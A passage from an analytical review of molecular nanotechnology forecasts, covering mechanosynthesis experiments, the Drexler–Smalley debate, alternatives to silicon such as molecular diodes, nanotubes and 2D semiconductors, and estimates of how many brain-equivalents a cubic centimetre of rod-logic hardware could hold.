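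Nobody has yet used mechanosynthesis to make a three-dimensional piece of diamond or a rod that slides in a channel, let alone a logic gate. Rintamaki's next milestone is a motor made this way. None existed in 2024, and the CBN papers do not report one. Chemists have made molecular motors by ordinary synthesis, but Rintamaki considers them far less capable than the ones Drexler designed.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

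Chemists had doubted since at least 1990 that such machines could work. Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, interviewed several at MIT. Robert Silby objected that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts, although they vibrate and bend. Rick Danheiser said that some of the structures Drexler drew for rod logic could not exist, though he welcomed the interest the idea brought to chemistry. Garfinkel argued that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom, because lone atoms stick to almost anything, but might not have enough energy to let go of it.

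Drexler replied in the same magazine that assemblers would not generally handle single atoms, though he admitted that some of his language had suggested they would. He said assemblers would position reactive groups of atoms to within a tenth of a nanometre, and each reaction would add one or several atoms to the product.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In 1999 he told Congress that nanotechnology's effects on health and wealth would at least equal those of microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and synthetic polymers combined. But he did not think that assemblers were possible, and he worried about public fear of "grey goo", an imagined catastrophe in which self-copying machines consume the Earth. Drexler had described this danger in 1986, and a widely read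 article in Wired had drawn new attention to it in 2000.

In Scientific American in September 2001, Smalley made two objections. The first, "fat fingers", was that an assembler would have to control all the atoms around a reaction, which would take about ten manipulators, and these would not fit at the reaction site because they are made of atoms too. The second, "sticky fingers", was that the atom would bond to the manipulator and not come off where it should, a problem Garfinkel had raised earlier.

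Drexler answered that his designs used a single tool, not a finger for each atom. The tool would hold a reactive group by a chemical bond, and the shapes of the tool and workpiece would determine which reaction took place. He also cited experiments in which researchers had placed individual atoms. He wrote Smalley two open letters, and in 2003 Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange between them. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children, and Drexler called for more research on complete systems. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the exchange had settled whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible.

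The CBN experiments now directly test both objections. Against the fat-fingers objection, one tool approaching from one side was enough to make the intended bond in most attempts. But crowding caused some errors. In nine of the 351 attempts in Cowie and colleagues' sequence, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off a neighbouring site instead of delivering its carbon.

The sticky-finger problem turned out to be real, but chemists could control it. When the surfaces separate, the tool delivers its carbon only if its bond to the carbon breaks before the bonds on the other side do. On bare silicon, the original tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the failures, the carbon stayed on the tool and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. On hydrogen-coated silicon with two prepared sites, the same tool succeeded 93 percent of the time.

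Blue and colleagues also used the stickiness. They shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the end of the tool more strongly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 attempts at 77 K. They call this "perfect selectivity", but 163 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2 percent.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for readers interested in cryonics, concludes that both objections have proved to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least in these limited systems. That seems right for the reactions tested so far. Smalley also doubted that a general-purpose assembler could exist, and a few reactions on silicon are little evidence either way. Each new material may need its own tools and prepared surface, and nobody knows how many of the reactions needed to make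 a sliding rod can be controlled.

### Protein design and soft machines

Researchers have largely achieved Drexler's first stage. They now use AI to predict how natural proteins fold and to design new ones, and pioneers of both won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) lists protein design, folded DNA structures and artificial molecular machines among the achievements that have made the science around Drexler's idea real, but says the molecular factory remains a long-term goal. No one has used designed proteins to build the stiff second-generation machines of the fourth stage.

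Richard Jones, a British physicist, doubts that this last step is possible. In his book *Soft Machines*, he argues that engineers should copy how biology works at this scale instead of shrinking ordinary machinery. Inside a cell, water is effectively very thick, surfaces stick together, and everything constantly shakes. Designers of rigid machines have to overcome these conditions, but cells use them. A protein chain folds because thermal motion lets it try many shapes and the attraction between its parts holds it in the right one. Muscle proteins produce force by changing shape. On this view, future molecular machines will be soft and work in water, more like enzymes than clocks.

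Drexler had anticipated part of this argument in 1981. He wrote that the absence of rigid molecular machines in nature does not show that they are impossible, because evolution can only produce what it can build up in small steps. Judging what is possible by what nature has produced would also lead one to conclude that bone is better than graphite composite, or that nerves carry signals faster than wires. Rintamaki adds that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with Jones's criticisms about thermal motion, mechanosynthesis and errors.

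Much of what Jones says about water would not apply to a finished diamond machine in a vacuum. But the protein route starts in water, and at some point floppy machines would have to build rigid ones and move them out of the water. Drexler argued in 1981 that anyone who denied this was possible would need a general principle that ruled it out. That was a fair challenge to people who called the step impossible, but it gave no method for carrying it out. The web notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995), whose author became an enthusiast around 1990, noted in July 2026 that even people inspired by Drexler had ended up working on much wetter and less orderly technology than he described.

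The choice between soft and rigid machines matters to the forecasts because soft ones are slow. According to Drexler's 1981 paper, a fast enzyme needs a millionth of a second for one reaction. A rod in his later computer design would move in a ten-thousandth of that time.

### Chemistry, money and products

Supporters of molecular manufacturing often blame its slow progress on funding. The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and according to Rintamaki the money went almost entirely to the small-scale chemistry and materials research that Smalley favoured. Drexler helped produce a research roadmap in 2007, but nobody funded it. Open Philanthropy found that the initiative's 2015 budget was over $1.5 billion, and that there was no focused programme on atomically precise manufacturing.

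Official reviews did not help much. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. The US National Academy of Sciences found no specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but said nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of reactions of such a system. It recommended funding experiments. Rintamaki thinks the damage to the field's reputation may have mattered more than the money, because for years many scientists dismissed the subject as pseudoscience.

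Zyvex's white paper identifies a commercial problem. Chip makers could improve their process gradually because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next. A company developing an assembler needs a similar series of valuable products that no other method can make more cheaply, but a slow machine that places a few atoms at a time makes almost nothing that anyone wants to buy.

Jones, by contrast, told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard, though he agreed that ambitious and uncertain projects had trouble getting grants. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. That is $15 million a year, or 1 percent of the American initiative's 2015 budget.

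CBN's project had roughly the amount of money Jones had suggested. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), its budget was 220 million Canadian dollars, including 40 million from the government. The project also had a possible early product, because CBN's sister company makes banknotes and passports and wanted security features too small to forge. Even a tiny structure might be valuable as such a feature.

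The results partly support the funding explanation. Within seven years of the announcement, one well-funded group had added carbon atoms mechanically, formed bonds between them and redesigned a tool to change its reaction. The field had achieved little of this kind in the two decades before. More money in 2000 would probably have produced such experiments earlier.

The chemistry is also difficult. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, described a five-year project to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. Seven years later, the published results were patterns of at most 18 added carbon atoms, and Blue and colleagues wrote that manufactured products were still in the future. Each reaction required a specially made molecule, a carefully prepared surface, a vacuum and extreme cold.

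The evidence therefore suggests that no one has built an assembler, and so no one has built a rod-logic computer, mainly because the chemistry is difficult. Few people tried because there was little funding, and private investors did not make up the shortfall because there was no early product. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of the technology, told Open Philanthropy that an advanced form of atomically precise manufacturing might take less than a decade with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. CBN had the investment but not the agreement. After seven years it was still working on the second of Rintamaki's five steps, which suggests that a decade was too optimistic even with good funding.

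## What happened to molecular circuits and other replacements for silicon

Unlike rod logic, most of the electronic alternatives did not need an assembler. Chemists could already synthesise molecules that conduct electricity, and physicists could make very small switches with existing tools. Mainstream laboratories therefore took these alternatives more seriously, and by 2000 several of the devices had worked on a small scale.

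### What working researchers expected

The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published three reviews of the candidates to replace silicon between 1996 and 1999. Montemerlo, Love and colleagues (1996), in *Technologies and Designs for Electronic Nanocomputers*, divided the designs into mechanical, chemical, quantum and electronic. They expected electronic ones to come first because industry had fifty years of experience with electronics. They thought the engineering of mechanical computers lagged behind, and suggested drawing up step-by-step plans for a simple one, such as a four-bit machine using rod logic.

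The smallest features on commercial chips were then about 350 nanometres across, and many researchers expected transistors to stop working properly below 100. Montemerlo and colleagues estimated that electronic nanocomputers could be up to 10,000 times as dense as the microcomputers of the day. The estimate was cautious, since shrinking every feature from 350 nanometres to 1 would fit about 120,000 times as many devices into the same area. A year later, in *Overview of Nanoelectronic Devices* (1997), Goldhaber-Gordon, Montemerlo and colleagues expected a gain of 100 to 1,000 times from combining quantum devices with ordinary transistors, and perhaps 10,000 or even 100,000 times from later technologies.

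Advocates of molecular nanotechnology promised far more. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit wrote of a trillionfold gain in computing. If they meant computing power per unit of volume, part of the difference comes from measuring by volume instead of area. Packing 10,000 times as many devices into an area means making each one 100 times smaller in both directions. Doing the same in the third direction would give a millionfold gain per unit of volume. Each device would then have to run a million times faster to reach a trillionfold gain.

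The MITRE reviews also discussed possible obstacles. Very thin wires have high resistance, which slows signals, and those made at the time often failed within 100 hours. Designers would have to connect billions or trillions of devices in an area that then held a few million, and each device would be less reliable than an ordinary transistor. Montemerlo and colleagues also raised the problem of heat, citing a calculation by J. S. Hall that if existing trends continued down to the molecular scale, a computer would give off as much heat per unit of volume as gunpowder.

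### Wires and diodes made from single molecules

In 1974 Ari Aviram and Mark Ratner proposed making a diode, or one-way conductor, from a single molecule. One half would give up electrons easily, the other would accept them easily, and an insulating bridge would separate the two. A voltage in one direction would line up the energy levels on either side of the bridge, letting electrons tunnel across. Lining them up in the other direction would take a much higher voltage.

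Two groups demonstrated molecular diodes in 1997, one led by Robert Metzger at the University of Alabama and the other by Mark Reed at Yale. The chemist James Tour had made molecular wires from chains of benzene rings, in which electrons travel through clouds of charge above and below the rings. In *Architectures for molecular electronic computers* (1999), Ellenbogen and Love gave the current through one such wire as about 30 billionths of an ampere, or 200 billion electrons a second. Reed's group had measured the current through about 1,000 molecules side by side, and the figure for a single molecule was that measurement divided by 1,000.

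Tour and Reed then made a different kind of diode by inserting two small insulating groups into a wire, with one ring between them. Electrons can cross this ring only if their energy matches one of its energy levels, so the current rises as the voltage approaches the right value and falls beyond it. In the first version, the peak current was only 1.3 times the current in the dip that followed, but a modified molecule raised the ratio to about 1,000.

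Ellenbogen and Love combined these parts on paper into AND, OR and XOR gates, and then into circuits that add binary numbers. Their half-adder, which adds two bits, would be a single molecule about 10 nanometres across and take up a millionth of the area of the equivalent silicon circuit. Chemists could make the wires in batches of about 10^23 identical copies, which seemed to avoid the slow work of placing atoms one at a time. Ellenbogen and Love thought somebody might soon build and test such circuits, but no laboratory seems to have made the adder.

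### Why diodes were not enough

One difficulty was connecting molecules to metal. Chemists usually attached them to gold with a sulphur atom at each end, which Tour called a "molecular alligator clip". Sulphur bonds well to gold but conducts poorly, because its electron orbitals do not match those of the gold. The current also depends on how the sulphur sits on the surface, so measurements of the same molecule could differ greatly.

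Joining molecules to each other caused another problem because molecules, unlike ordinary components, can work differently once connected. When two molecules bond, their electrons spread out over both, so a diode that works by itself may behave differently as part of an adder.

Diodes also cannot amplify a signal. A transistor uses a weak signal to control a stronger current from the power supply, so it can restore the signal at every stage. A diode can only pass on some of the current it receives. If a signal divides equally between two gates at each of ten stages, each of the final gates gets about a thousandth of the original current. Ellenbogen and Love concluded that large circuits would probably need a molecular transistor.

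The circuits might also have been very slow. According to Ellenbogen and Love, the first Tour-Reed diode passed only about 87,000 electrons a second, and their XOR gate needed a diode of this type. Even if one electron were enough to represent a bit, the gate could handle only about 87,000 bits a second, while conventional chips ran at several hundred megahertz. A millionfold gain in density would then give only about 170 times as many operations per second per unit of area as a 500 MHz chip. If each bit took 100 electrons, which Ellenbogen and Love considered possible, the gain would be less than twofold.

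They nevertheless compared their circuits with the brain, which they credited with 10^14 instructions a second, the same as Moravec's estimate. They calculated that 100,000 molecular versions of a Pentium chip would match it in a tenth of the area of one real Pentium. But this assumes each molecular version is as fast as the original. At 87,000 operations a second instead of 500 million, matching the brain would take about 570 square centimetres, nearly the area of a sheet of A4 paper.

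### Schön's molecular transistors

In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, appeared to supply the missing transistor. He and two colleagues reported a transistor whose channel was a single layer of molecules and which could amplify a signal. A second paper reported the same effect in individual molecules. The journal Science named molecular circuits its breakthrough of the year.

In 2002 other physicists noticed that graphs from different experiments by Schön contained identical random noise, which should differ from one experiment to the next. Bell Labs asked a committee of outside scientists to investigate. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his original data. The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined and cleared his co-authors of misconduct. Bell Labs dismissed him, and journals retracted many of his papers, including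 those on molecular transistors.

Molecular transistors proved possible despite the fraud. Groups at Cornell and Harvard made real ones in 2002, and Reed's group made one from a benzene molecule in 2009. But these worked at temperatures close to absolute zero, and researchers made them one at a time by breaking a thin wire and hoping that a molecule would bridge the gap. Such a small channel is also hard to control, because the metal contacts are so close together that they shield the molecule from the gate's electric field.

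Molecular electronics is still mainly a way to study how molecules conduct electricity. One practical use is in sensors. In 2022 a San Diego company, Roswell Biotechnologies, and its academic partners described a chip with about 16,000 molecular sensors, but ordinary silicon circuits amplified and processed the signals.

### Crossbar arrays

A crossbar is one set of parallel wires laid across another, with a switch at every crossing. A thousand wires in each direction provide a million switches, and a circuit can select any of them by choosing one wire from each set, which makes the wiring much simpler. The pattern is also so regular that chemists hoped molecules could assemble themselves into much of it.

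Self-assembly would leave many defects, but Hewlett-Packard had found a way to tolerate them. Its experimental computer Teramac, which researchers described in 1998, was built from ordinary silicon chips and had about 220,000 defects. Software tested the machine, mapped the faulty parts and arranged each calculation to avoid them. A molecular crossbar could work the same way if enough of its switches worked and the machine had some reliable circuits to do the testing.

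In 1999 researchers from Hewlett-Packard and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) put rotaxanes at the crossings. A rotaxane is a molecule with a ring threaded onto a shaft. Goldhaber-Gordon and colleagues had described an earlier rotaxane whose ring spent 84 percent of its time at one position and 16 percent at another. Removing an electron from the first position made it repel the ring, which then spent most of its time at the second. But the 84 to 16 split corresponds to an energy difference of only 1.7 kT, so thermal motion would often put the ring in the wrong place.

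The 1999 crossbar avoided this problem because a voltage turned each switch off permanently. An engineer could therefore set up a circuit once but not change it. Later molecules switched in both directions, and in 2007 researchers at Caltech and UCLA made a memory with 160,000 crossings. Its density was 10^11 bits per square centimetre, which they expected conventional memory to reach in about 2020. They tested only a small part of it, and many of the bits in that part were faulty.

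By then it was unclear whether the molecules caused all the switching. Hewlett-Packard found that a simple fatty acid with no moving ring could give similar results, apparently because the voltage changed the metal contacts or formed tiny metal filaments between them. The company later made crossbar switches from titanium dioxide instead. From 2017 Intel sold a crossbar memory that had no molecular switches, but in 2022 it announced that it was closing the business. The crossbar still depended on silicon transistors around its edges to amplify the signals and select the wires.

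### Quantum-dot cells

Quantum-dot cells were supposed to eliminate most of the wiring. A quantum dot is a region so small that it can hold just one or a few electrons. Craig Lent, Douglas Tougaw and Wolfgang Porod proposed a square cell with a dot at each corner, a fifth in the middle and two extra electrons. The electrons repel each other, so they settle at opposite corners. One diagonal represents 0 and the other 1.

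The electrons in one cell also push on those in the next, so a row of cells passes a bit along without any current flowing between them. A majority gate has three input cells around a central cell, which takes the value that at least two of the inputs share. It works as an AND gate if one input is fixed at 0, and as an OR gate if one is fixed at 1.

In 1996 Montemerlo and colleagues noted that researchers could make individual quantum dots but that the cells were still theoretical. Lent and Porod's colleagues at the University of Notre Dame demonstrated a cell in 1997 and a majority gate in 1999. Both used aluminium dots and had to be kept within about a tenth of a degree of absolute zero, because thermal motion would otherwise have overwhelmed the weak repulsion between the electrons.

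Smaller quantum-dot cells can run at higher temperatures because their electrons are closer together and repel each other more strongly. Smaller single-electron transistors, which Moravec expected the industry to adopt, can also run at higher temperatures. According to Montemerlo and colleagues, one 30 nanometres across worked at 150 K but not at room temperature. In 2018 a group at the University of Alberta made an OR gate by removing single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. The gate covered less than 30 square nanometres, but it still had to be cooled to a few kelvins. For comparison, a cube with the volume of Drexler's interlock would have faces of about 6 square nanometres. Nobody has made a processor from quantum-dot cells.

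### Computing with DNA

DNA computing was the only one of MITRE's four types that had performed a calculation by 1996. In 1994, the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA to find a route that visited each point in a seven-point network once. He made short strands to represent the points and the connections between them. Matching strands stuck together at random to form a huge number of possible routes, and Adleman filtered out the wrong ones with standard laboratory methods.

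Montemerlo and colleagues estimated that such a calculation uses about 10^17 strands, far more than the number of processors in any supercomputer. But the laboratory work took Adleman about a week, so even if each strand counts as one operation, the speed was about 1.7 × 10^11 operations a second, roughly a tenth of that of the fastest supercomputer of 1997.

The method also needs far more DNA as the problem grows. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated that a network of 200 points would take DNA weighing more than the Earth. In 2002 Adleman's group solved a problem with about a million possible answers, which an ordinary computer can check in well under a second.

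Researchers have since turned to DNA logic gates, in which an incoming strand pushes another strand off its partner. The released strand is the output and can trigger the next gate. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree at Caltech used 130 strands to calculate the square roots of four-bit numbers, rounded down. The calculation took hours. Such circuits may be useful for detecting or controlling other molecules, but they are far too slow to replace silicon.

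### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a cylinder of carbon atoms, often only 1 or 2 nanometres wide. To make a transistor, engineers connect a semiconducting nanotube to a metal contact at each end and place a gate beside it. The voltage on the gate determines whether current can flow through the tube. Unlike a molecular diode, this transistor can amplify a signal.

In 1997 Goldhaber-Gordon and colleagues reported that nanotubes might in theory act as switches, but warned that the electrical properties of the common nested kind varied greatly from tube to tube. Groups at Delft and IBM made the first nanotube transistors from single tubes in 1998. Kurzweil soon based one of his best-known hardware figures on nanotube circuits.

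The main obstacle was that about a third of nanotubes behave as metals, depending on how their atoms are arranged. A metallic tube conducts all the time, so a transistor that contains one may never switch off. A transistor with ten randomly chosen tubes would have a less than 2 percent chance of containing only semiconducting ones. Manufacturers also have to lay the tubes close together and in the same direction.

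In 2013, Stanford researchers built a simple nanotube computer with 178 transistors. In 2019, a group at MIT built RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor with about 14,700. The group found that some combinations of gates tolerate metallic tubes better than others. By avoiding the sensitive combinations, it could use material in which one tube in 10,000 was metallic, instead of about one in 100 million. RV16X-NANO's transistors switched about a million times a second, roughly a thousandth of the speed of silicon.

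RV16X-NANO still seems to be the largest nanotube processor. In 2024 a group at Peking University described a nanotube chip for AI calculations, but it had only about 3,000 transistors. In 2017 researchers at the same university had made individual nanotube transistors that outperformed silicon ones of similar size, but the difficulty is making billions of them that all work.

### Semiconductors a few atoms thick

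The most active alternative to silicon now is a group of materials that the 1990s forecasts did not emphasise. These materials, such as molybdenum disulphide, form sheets only three atoms thick, which engineers call two-dimensional. In a very short silicon transistor, current can leak through the part of the channel furthest from the gate. In a sheet this thin, no part of the channel is far from the gate, so the gate can switch the current off more completely. According to Evertiq's *Ny studie* (2026), researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Stanford found that they could make transistors from two-dimensional materials very small without reducing their performance.

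The largest processor of this kind appears to be WUJI, which a team at Fudan University in Shanghai described in 2025. It has 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors. China Daily's *Fudan team develops new kind of chips* (2025) gives the previous record as 115, but the team's own paper, *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*, says earlier circuits had reached a few hundred. The lower figure probably refers only to processors.

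WUJI can execute standard 32-bit instructions, but it ran at 1 kHz and used 0.43 milliwatts. That is about 73 trillionths of a joule per transistor in each cycle, about 24,000 times Thornton's estimate for one ordinary switching operation. The comparison is rough because some of WUJI's transistors probably drew current even when not switching. Its makers do not present it as a general replacement for silicon. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) quotes them on newer uses such as edge computing, or processing data close to where a device collects it.

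Manufacturing has also been a problem for two-dimensional transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shows 300 mm fab compatible integration of 2D transistor contacts* explains that laboratories had made them for more than a decade, but on small wafers, with special tools and fragile methods. In June 2026 the Belgian research centre imec, working with the chip maker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML, reported transistors on the 300-millimetre wafers that modern factories use. Design & Reuse's *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* gives a channel length of 28 nanometres and a spacing of 50 nanometres, close enough for the most advanced chips. The wafer had both transistor types that CMOS circuits need, and James (2026) reports in *Post-silicon era gets closer* that the researchers made them with standard production tools.

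About 94 percent of the transistors worked. This is a good result for a new process, but at that rate a circuit of 100 transistors would have only about a one-in-500 chance of having no faulty ones. A chip with a billion transistors would need a failure rate below one in a billion to have an even chance of being perfect.

The table compares the largest processors with two silicon chips. The Pentium figures come from the MITRE reviews, and those for IBM's chip from Greene (2026), *IBM creates world's first sub-1nm computer chip*.

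| Chip | Material | Transistors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WUJI, 2025 | molybdenum disulphide | 5,900 | 1 kHz |
| RV16X-NANO, 2019 | carbon nanotubes | about 14,700 | about 1 MHz |
| Pentium, 1990s | silicon | 3.2 million | several hundred MHz |
| IBM's chip, 2026 | silicon | 100 billion | 50% better performance than the current generation |

The two alternatives have reached about the same transistor count as silicon had in the 1970s. IBM's chip is roughly the size of a fingernail and has about 30,000 times as many transistors as the Pentium, which was about a square centimetre. Silicon has therefore achieved the 10,000-fold increase in density that Montemerlo and colleagues expected from its successors.

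## How gate counts became brains in a cubic centimetre

Forecasters converted molecular hardware into human brains in two ways. In 1986 Drexler compared how fast signals move in a brain and in a circuit. Later writers divided the number of operations a block of hardware could perform each second by an estimate for the brain. Both methods gave a factor of about a million, but the first measures signal speed and the second measures total computing capacity.

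### Drexler's coffee-mug computer

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler noted that a synapse takes thousandths of a second to respond, and that experimental electronic switches were already about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals about a million times faster. He based his estimate on the smaller ratio, about a million, because very fast switches would spend most of their time waiting for signals to arrive.

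Drexler imagined a mainly electronic machine. An electronic switch would replace each synapse, with a mechanical nanocomputer and some molecular machinery beside it. These would rebuild the switch in response to the signals passing through it, much as a synapse changes when a brain learns. He thought the whole structure would fit into less than a cubic centimetre.

Bostrom's later figures imply 5 × 10^14 synapses, so in a cubic centimetre each synapse would have a cube about 126 nanometres across. Drexler's 1992 sample processor, at 400 nanometres across, would be much too big. The simpler processor that Freitas describes, at 33 nanometres across, would fit and leave room for other parts.

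Packing the circuits so tightly would also shorten the wires, and Drexler expected this to raise the speed advantage above ten million. Signal crossing times are consistent with his estimate. A signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, while an electronic signal travelling at 10^8 metres a second crosses one centimetre in 0.1 nanoseconds, 15 million times faster.

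Drexler expected heat to be the limit, so he described a more cautious design that would run a million times as fast as a brain and give off a million times as much heat. The design was a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels. A brain uses about 15 watts, so the block would give off about 15 megawatts. He proposed to cool it with three tonnes of water a minute, or 50 kilograms a second. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,190 joules, so the water would warm by about 72 °C. If it went in at room temperature, it would come out nearly boiling.

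A mug holds about 300 cubic centimetres, so the mug-sized block would produce 50 kilowatts of heat per cubic centimetre, half of what Drexler later thought he could remove. The cooling water would flow through a pipe 8 centimetres wide at about 10 metres a second, which is fast but not absurd.

The energy estimate was also fairly cautious, because Drexler assumed only that his molecular circuits would be as efficient as nerves. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second on 15 watts, each operation uses 1.5 × 10^-14 joules, about half of what a good silicon chip of 1997 lost when it charged one point in a circuit.

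He also estimated that the machine would do as much design work every ten seconds as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. Ten seconds at a million times normal speed is about 2,800 hours, and a year of eight-hour days with no days off is 2,920, so the estimate is about right if the machine thinks like an engineer.

### Dividing by a brain

After 1992, writers could start from total computing capacity instead of speed. By Drexler's figures, a cubic centimetre of rod logic would execute 10^21 instructions a second. Dividing this by Bostrom's lower figure for the brain, 10^14, gives ten million brains, while his upper figure, 10^17, gives ten thousand.

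In *Singularity*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) chose a number between the two. He wrote that Drexler had sketched a mechanical nanocomputer the size of a sugar cube with "one million times" the processing power of a human brain. He did not show the calculation, but his figure implies about 10^15 ops per brain.

That figure is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's own paper. The post was about uploads, which are copies of particular brains, and he had estimated in the paper that simulating a brain neuron by neuron would take about 10^17 ops. By that estimate, the sugar cube would have the power of 10,000 brains. Bostrom concluded that an upload would experience more than two thousand years in a day, but at 10,000 times normal speed it would experience only 27 years.

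*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives other estimates of the brain's computing speed, ranging from 10^12 to 10^17 operations a second depending on the method, so the same cubic centimetre could equal between ten thousand and a billion brains.

Units could also be lost as the numbers spread. Chris Worth's enthusiastic review of *Nanosystems* for the website Slashdot said that one 400-nanometre processor would perform 10^16 instructions a second. Drexler's figure was 10^16 instructions a second per watt, and one processor would execute only about 10^9 a second. The review therefore gave a processor smaller than most bacteria ten times the computing power that Bostrom estimated for a human brain in 1998.

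Drexler predicted in 2006 that a molecular factory could make "billion-processor laptops" with about ten cents' worth of raw materials each. If these used his 1992 processor design, a laptop would need 60 watts and execute 10^18 instructions a second. That would match a thousand brains if each brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or ten if each performs 10^17. The processors would fill a cube 0.4 millimetres across.

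### What counts as one operation

The division is valid only if one instruction is equivalent to one of the brain's operations. Bostrom's upper figure is a count of bits arriving at synapses, based on 5 × 10^16 signals a second, each carrying five bits. To simulate each signal, a processor has to look up the strength of the synapse, multiply, add the result to the state of the receiving neuron and store it. If that takes ten instructions, a brain needs 5 × 10^17 instructions a second, and the cubic centimetre equals 2,000 brains. A simulation that also followed the chemistry inside each neuron would need far more instructions.

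But a general-purpose processor is a wasteful way to imitate a synapse. Drexler's sample processor has a million interlocks and dissipates about 60,000 zJ per instruction. Suppose a special-purpose circuit could handle each synaptic signal with 1,000 interlocks and ten register resets. By Drexler's figures for friction and the Landauer limit, it would dissipate about 42 zJ per signal. With 100 kilowatts of cooling, such circuits could handle 2.4 × 10^24 signals a second, enough for almost 50 million brains. Nobody designed this circuit, and 1,000 interlocks may be too few. Still, the example shows that the choice between programmable and special-purpose hardware can matter more than the estimate of the brain's processing rate.

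Bostrom's lower figure doesn't depend on assumptions about synapses, because it comes from Moravec, who counted instructions in robot-vision programs. Using it for uploads is a problem, however, because an upload is supposed to preserve a particular person, and a program can do the same job as the retina without preserving anything about that person's retina.

A better way to compare a future computer with a task is to model how the task would run on it. DeBenedictis (2004), in *Taking ASCI Supercomputing to the End Game*, did this for physics simulations at Sandia National Laboratories and included expected advances in transistors and cooling. The forecasters could not model a mind this way because no one had a program for it.

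### Memory

A million brains would also need memory storage. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites estimates of 10^13 to 10^15 bits for one brain, assuming about one bit per synapse. Freitas estimates that mechanical registers could store about 10^7 bits in a cubic micrometre, or 10^19 in a cubic centimetre. At that density, a million different brains of 10^15 bits each would need 100 cubic centimetres of memory, a hundred times the volume of the computer.

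Molecular tape would be much more compact. Freitas gives a density of 10^10 bits per cubic micrometre, which would fit the same million brains into a tenth of a cubic centimetre, but he puts the reading speed at about 10^9 bits a second. If each cubic micrometre has one reader, reading all its tape once takes about ten seconds. A synapse's stored strength may have to be read a hundred times a second, so tape would suit archives better than working memory.

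Estimates of a mind's storage needs vary even more than estimates of its speed. Minsky told Freitas and Merkle that a person's knowledge might come to a few hundred megabytes, small enough for a CD-ROM. The registers inside the 10^12 processors of a cooled cubic centimetre could hold a million minds of that size. But storing a lifetime of sensory input might take 2.2 × 10^18 bits, which would fill about a fifth of a cubic centimetre of registers for a single mind. Minsky was estimating the knowledge an AI might need, and an upload would also need the wiring of the brain that held it.

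### A million brains or one fast brain

A machine with the computing power of a million brains could simulate a million people at normal speed. It could simulate one person a million times as fast only if it also completed each step of that person's thinking in a millionth of the time.

Bostrom moved directly from the first claim to the second, but Drexler's 1992 design makes that inference doubtful. If a synapse takes a thousandth of a second to respond, a mind running a million times as fast has a nanosecond for the same step. That is one clock cycle of Drexler's processor, enough for a single instruction, and adding more processors would not let any of them execute more than one in that time.

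Communication speed is an even tighter limit. In Rintamaki's reading, Drexler's design sends signals along rods at about 1.7 kilometres a second. A signal would take about 6 microseconds to cross a sugar cube, while a fast nerve signal crosses a brain in 1.5 milliseconds. On this measure, the mechanical computer is only about 250 times as fast as the brain. Electrical or optical connections between the processors would remove this limit, but then the machine would no longer be purely mechanical.

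Drexler's 1986 block avoided both difficulties by using electronics for the signals and giving each synapse its own switch. Its figure of a million was a ratio of speeds from the start. Bostrom expected uploads to design electronic nanocomputers soon after they began running, so he could have reached a similar speed indirectly. An upload that started at 250 times normal speed would experience about eight months in its first day, which is not much time to invent a new kind of computer.

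Memory is less of a problem for one fast mind than for a million slow ones. A single brain's 10^15 bits would fit into a tenth of a cubic millimetre of registers. The processors would have to reach the right bits very quickly, which again favours short distances and fast connections.

### Heat and friction

Cooling limits the cubic-centimetre computer to 10^21 instructions a second. Freitas's rounded figure is ten times higher and would require removing a megawatt of heat.

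Weaker cooling would reduce the total in proportion. *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, a slide, lists cooling capacities of 10 kilowatts per square centimetre for Drexler's branching channels and 100 watts per square centimetre for passive cooling. A centimetre cube has six square centimetres of surface, so passive cooling would remove 600 watts. At Drexler's efficiency, 600 watts would support 6 × 10^18 instructions a second, or 6,000 brains at 10^15 operations a second each.

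Merkle suggested that nearly reversible computing could reduce energy use a hundredfold, but processors of Drexler's size would fill the cube after about a tenfold increase in the number of brains. In a fixed volume, most of the benefit would therefore be a cooler machine.

The next table starts with Bostrom's million and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Brains per cubic centimetre |
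|---|---|
| 10^21 instructions a second, 10^15 per brain | 1 million |
| A brain needs 10^12 | 1 billion |
| A brain needs 10^14 | 10 million |
| A brain needs 10^17 | 10,000 |
| Ten instructions for each synaptic signal | 2,000 |
| Cooling removes a megawatt | 10 million |
| Passive cooling only | 6,000 |
| Interlocks lose 100 times as much energy | 45,000 |

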